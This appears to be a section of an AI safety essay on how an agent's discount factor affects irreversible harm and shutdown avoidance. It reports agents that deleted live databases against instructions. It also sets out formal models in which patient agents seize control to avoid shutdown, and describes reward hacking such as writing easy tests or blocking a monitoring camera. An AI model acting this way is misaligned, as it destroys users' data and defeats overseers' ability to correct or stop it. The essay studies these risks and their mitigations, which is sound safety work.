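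In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that prompts emphasising the future led reasoning models to choose later rewards. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to shift its preference. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of the model choosing a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, but stronger settings made its writing worse.

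These tests may also measure financial knowledge rather than patience. The test in *EconEvals* (2025) asks the model to choose for a user between $100 now and another sum later. A model trained on facts about interest rates can answer as a financial adviser would, even if it has no preference about timing. The studies all tested finished models, and none compared copies trained with different values of γ, so they can't show how the training discount affects the preference a model expresses, or whether either the discount or the preference predicts what the model does with a dangerous command.

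### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. It had been told not to proceed without human approval. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and, according to SFist (2025), announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and make it easier to undo changes. Replit recovered the data, according to an interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

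The second case did more lasting damage. In April 2026, a coding agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. A single command also erased the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

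TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The cloud provider let one command delete everything without confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the live data. The agent also had access to a credential with far broader permissions than its task required. PocketOS had to rebuild some of its data by hand.

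No evidence links either deletion to discounting. The reports describe ignored instructions, misunderstandings, broad permissions and missing safeguards. The Replit agent's claim that it panicked isn't good evidence of what caused its behaviour, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause. Training in short episodes in a disposable container might teach an agent to treat deletion too lightly, but we can't conclude that from these two cases. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, penalise only one for damage outside its task, and compare how often each deletes things it shouldn't.

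### Patience and shutdown

Making an agent more patient has a drawback that the example of the robot and the ditch doesn't show. If the agent earns no reward after people switch it off, shutdown meets the definition of ruin, and a higher γ makes the agent more willing to give something up to prevent it.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that for most reward functions in a broad class of environments, the best policy keeps options open and avoids shutdown when γ is close to 1. Suppose a very patient agent can end up in any of ten permanent states, one of which is being switched off. If each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, the agent will prefer to stay on for nine in ten reward functions. Designers don't pick reward functions at random, so that proportion may not hold for the systems they build.

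Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, makes the role of γ explicit. An agent earns a reward of 1 per step, and people shut it down with probability s at each step. It can instead seize control, which costs it the current reward plus some further amount C and removes the danger for good. Seizing control is worth γ/(1−γ) − C, while cooperating is worth 1/(1−γ(1−s)). If C is zero, the agent prefers to seize control when

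γ > 1/(1+√s)

For a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the threshold is about 0.91, or an effective horizon of 11 steps. A longer horizon gives people more time to shut the agent down and increases what the agent loses from each shutdown. The expected loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the horizon, which is why the threshold involves a square root.

The same formulas give the largest C the agent would pay, in steps of reward:

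| Discount factor γ | 1% chance of shutdown per step | 0.1% chance | 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| 0.99 | 49 | 8 | refuses |
| 0.999 | 908 | 499 | 90 |

This is the same decision the robot faced with the landslides, except that the threat comes from people. Saklakov assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead leads to immediate shutdown, and C is zero, an agent facing a 1% chance of shutdown per step will try as long as the chance of failure is below 49% at γ = 0.99, or 91% at γ = 0.999. Patience therefore makes an agent accept a large risk of ruin to escape a continuing threat, even though it also makes the agent refuse a small risk of ruin for a brief gain.

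Saklakov's conclusion that almost any misaligned agent would try to seize control is stronger than the model supports. Turner and co-authors' result applies to most reward functions, not almost all. The model also fixes the chance of shutdown, although people might lower it for an agent that cooperates. The model represents a well-aligned agent by making C enormous, which assumes without showing that designers can build one.

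A designer could try to make the agent indifferent to shutdown by giving it the same reward afterward as before, but the two rewards have to match exactly. If the reward per step is 1% lower after shutdown, the agent will give up about one step's reward to prevent shutdown at γ = 0.99, and about ten steps' at 0.999. If it is 1% higher, the agent will give up the same amounts to cause shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves a much more general result: under conditions that look harmless, agents will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, and more patient agents will give up more to do so.

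In a task that ends, an agent still has an incentive to avoid shutdown, but only until the last turn. Suppose a language-model agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing a 100-turn task and faces a 1% chance of shutdown on each turn. It has a 37% chance of finishing, so spending a turn to disable the shutdown mechanism could nearly triple its expected reward. But an agent learns to disable the mechanism only if its training includes shutdowns it could have prevented.

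Utility Engineering asked existing models to rate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models objected more to losing their stronger preferences, but the paper says this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. It didn't test whether the more patient models objected more.

### Training an agent to look only one step ahead

Some researchers reduce the agent's patience on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent still carries out tasks with several steps, but training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer thinks it is. Later rewards don't count toward earlier steps, as if γ were 0.

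MONA is meant to prevent tricks that earn reward only after several steps. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. In another, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could collect more reward by first blocking the camera that monitored it. Ordinary training produced this trick, while MONA led to the intended behaviour. The overseer didn't have to recognise the trick, because the agent got no credit for the later reward that made it worthwhile.

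An agent trained with this method can't learn a good long-term strategy from its eventual success if the overseer doesn't see the value of the early steps. It can still learn tricks that earn reward within a single step.

With a γ of 0, the robot would take the shortcut at the ditch at any risk unless the overseer's approval made up for its lack of foresight. If the overseer subtracts the expected loss of future reward from its approval, using γ = 0.999, the robot's risk threshold is 0.025%, the same as if the robot itself used that γ. But this works only for dangers the overseer knows about. If the overseer doesn't know about corrosion, the robot will drive through salt water no matter how often earlier robots broke down.

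The short horizon has a clear advantage for shutdown. With γ = 0, Saklakov's agent gives no weight to future rewards, so it has nothing to gain by giving up its current reward to seize control. It would seize control only if the overseer's approval rewarded that action.

### Comparing the practical choices

A designer who wants fewer irreversible mistakes can change the agent's patience, measure safety separately, or leave some decisions to people:

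| Choice | Effect on the risk of ruin | Effect on the incentive to avoid shutdown | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise γ from 0.99 to 0.999 | Ten times lower for the one-off shortcut, unchanged for the permanent upgrade | Much stronger | About ten times as much noise |
| Give harm its own, higher discount factor | Late harm counts for more | None, unless staying on prevents harm | The agent has to predict distant harm |
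| Cap the probability of irreversible harm | Stays below the cap if the estimates are right | None, unless staying on prevents harm | Many test runs |
| Require human approval | Falls with the share of bad actions the reviewer stops | None directly, but a reason to avoid the reviewer | People's time |

Developers can't raise γ for language-model agents that already use γ = 1, but they can make episodes longer, or inspect the system at the end of each episode and subtract reward for lasting damage. The second approach, like penalising the robot's first rust, works only if someone knows what to look for.

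A separate discount factor for safety lets a designer combine a short horizon for the task with a long one for harm. With a discount factor of 0.999, damage 300 steps away keeps 74% of its weight, compared with 5% at 0.99 and almost nothing at 0.9. The agent can then give weight to late damage without valuing its own future reward more. But if it expects harm to happen in its absence, the long horizon also gives it a new reason to avoid being switched off. For example, a robot that guards a dam might resist shutdown during a flood. Counting only harm that the agent itself causes would help, though it may be hard to distinguish from other harm.

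A direct cap on the probability of harm avoids discounting harm within an episode, but it is hard to verify for rare events. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1% per run, a designer needs about 3,000 test runs without a failure. Keeping to a cap throughout training takes far more runs. The guarantee that Mestres and colleagues prove requires about 120,000 runs per update to estimate the probability of a violation to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, and even more to estimate the direction of the update. Their trained policies worked on a real humanoid and a real drone, although the experiments didn't meet all of the theory's assumptions. Runs on this scale are possible only in a simulator, which may not include the accident the cap is meant to prevent.

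Requiring human approval works whatever the agent's discount factor, provided that the agent can't act without approval. The Replit agent was told to ask first and went ahead anyway. If the database had refused the command until a person confirmed it, the instruction wouldn't have mattered. The designer still has to decide which actions need confirmation, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. If asking takes a turn and every turn reduces the reward, training also teaches the agent to ask less often.

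Sometimes the designer can remove the trap instead. If the agent has no permission to delete a backup, lost data can be restored from it, whatever the agent's discount factor. Replit could restore Lemkin's data, but PocketOS lost its backups along with its database.
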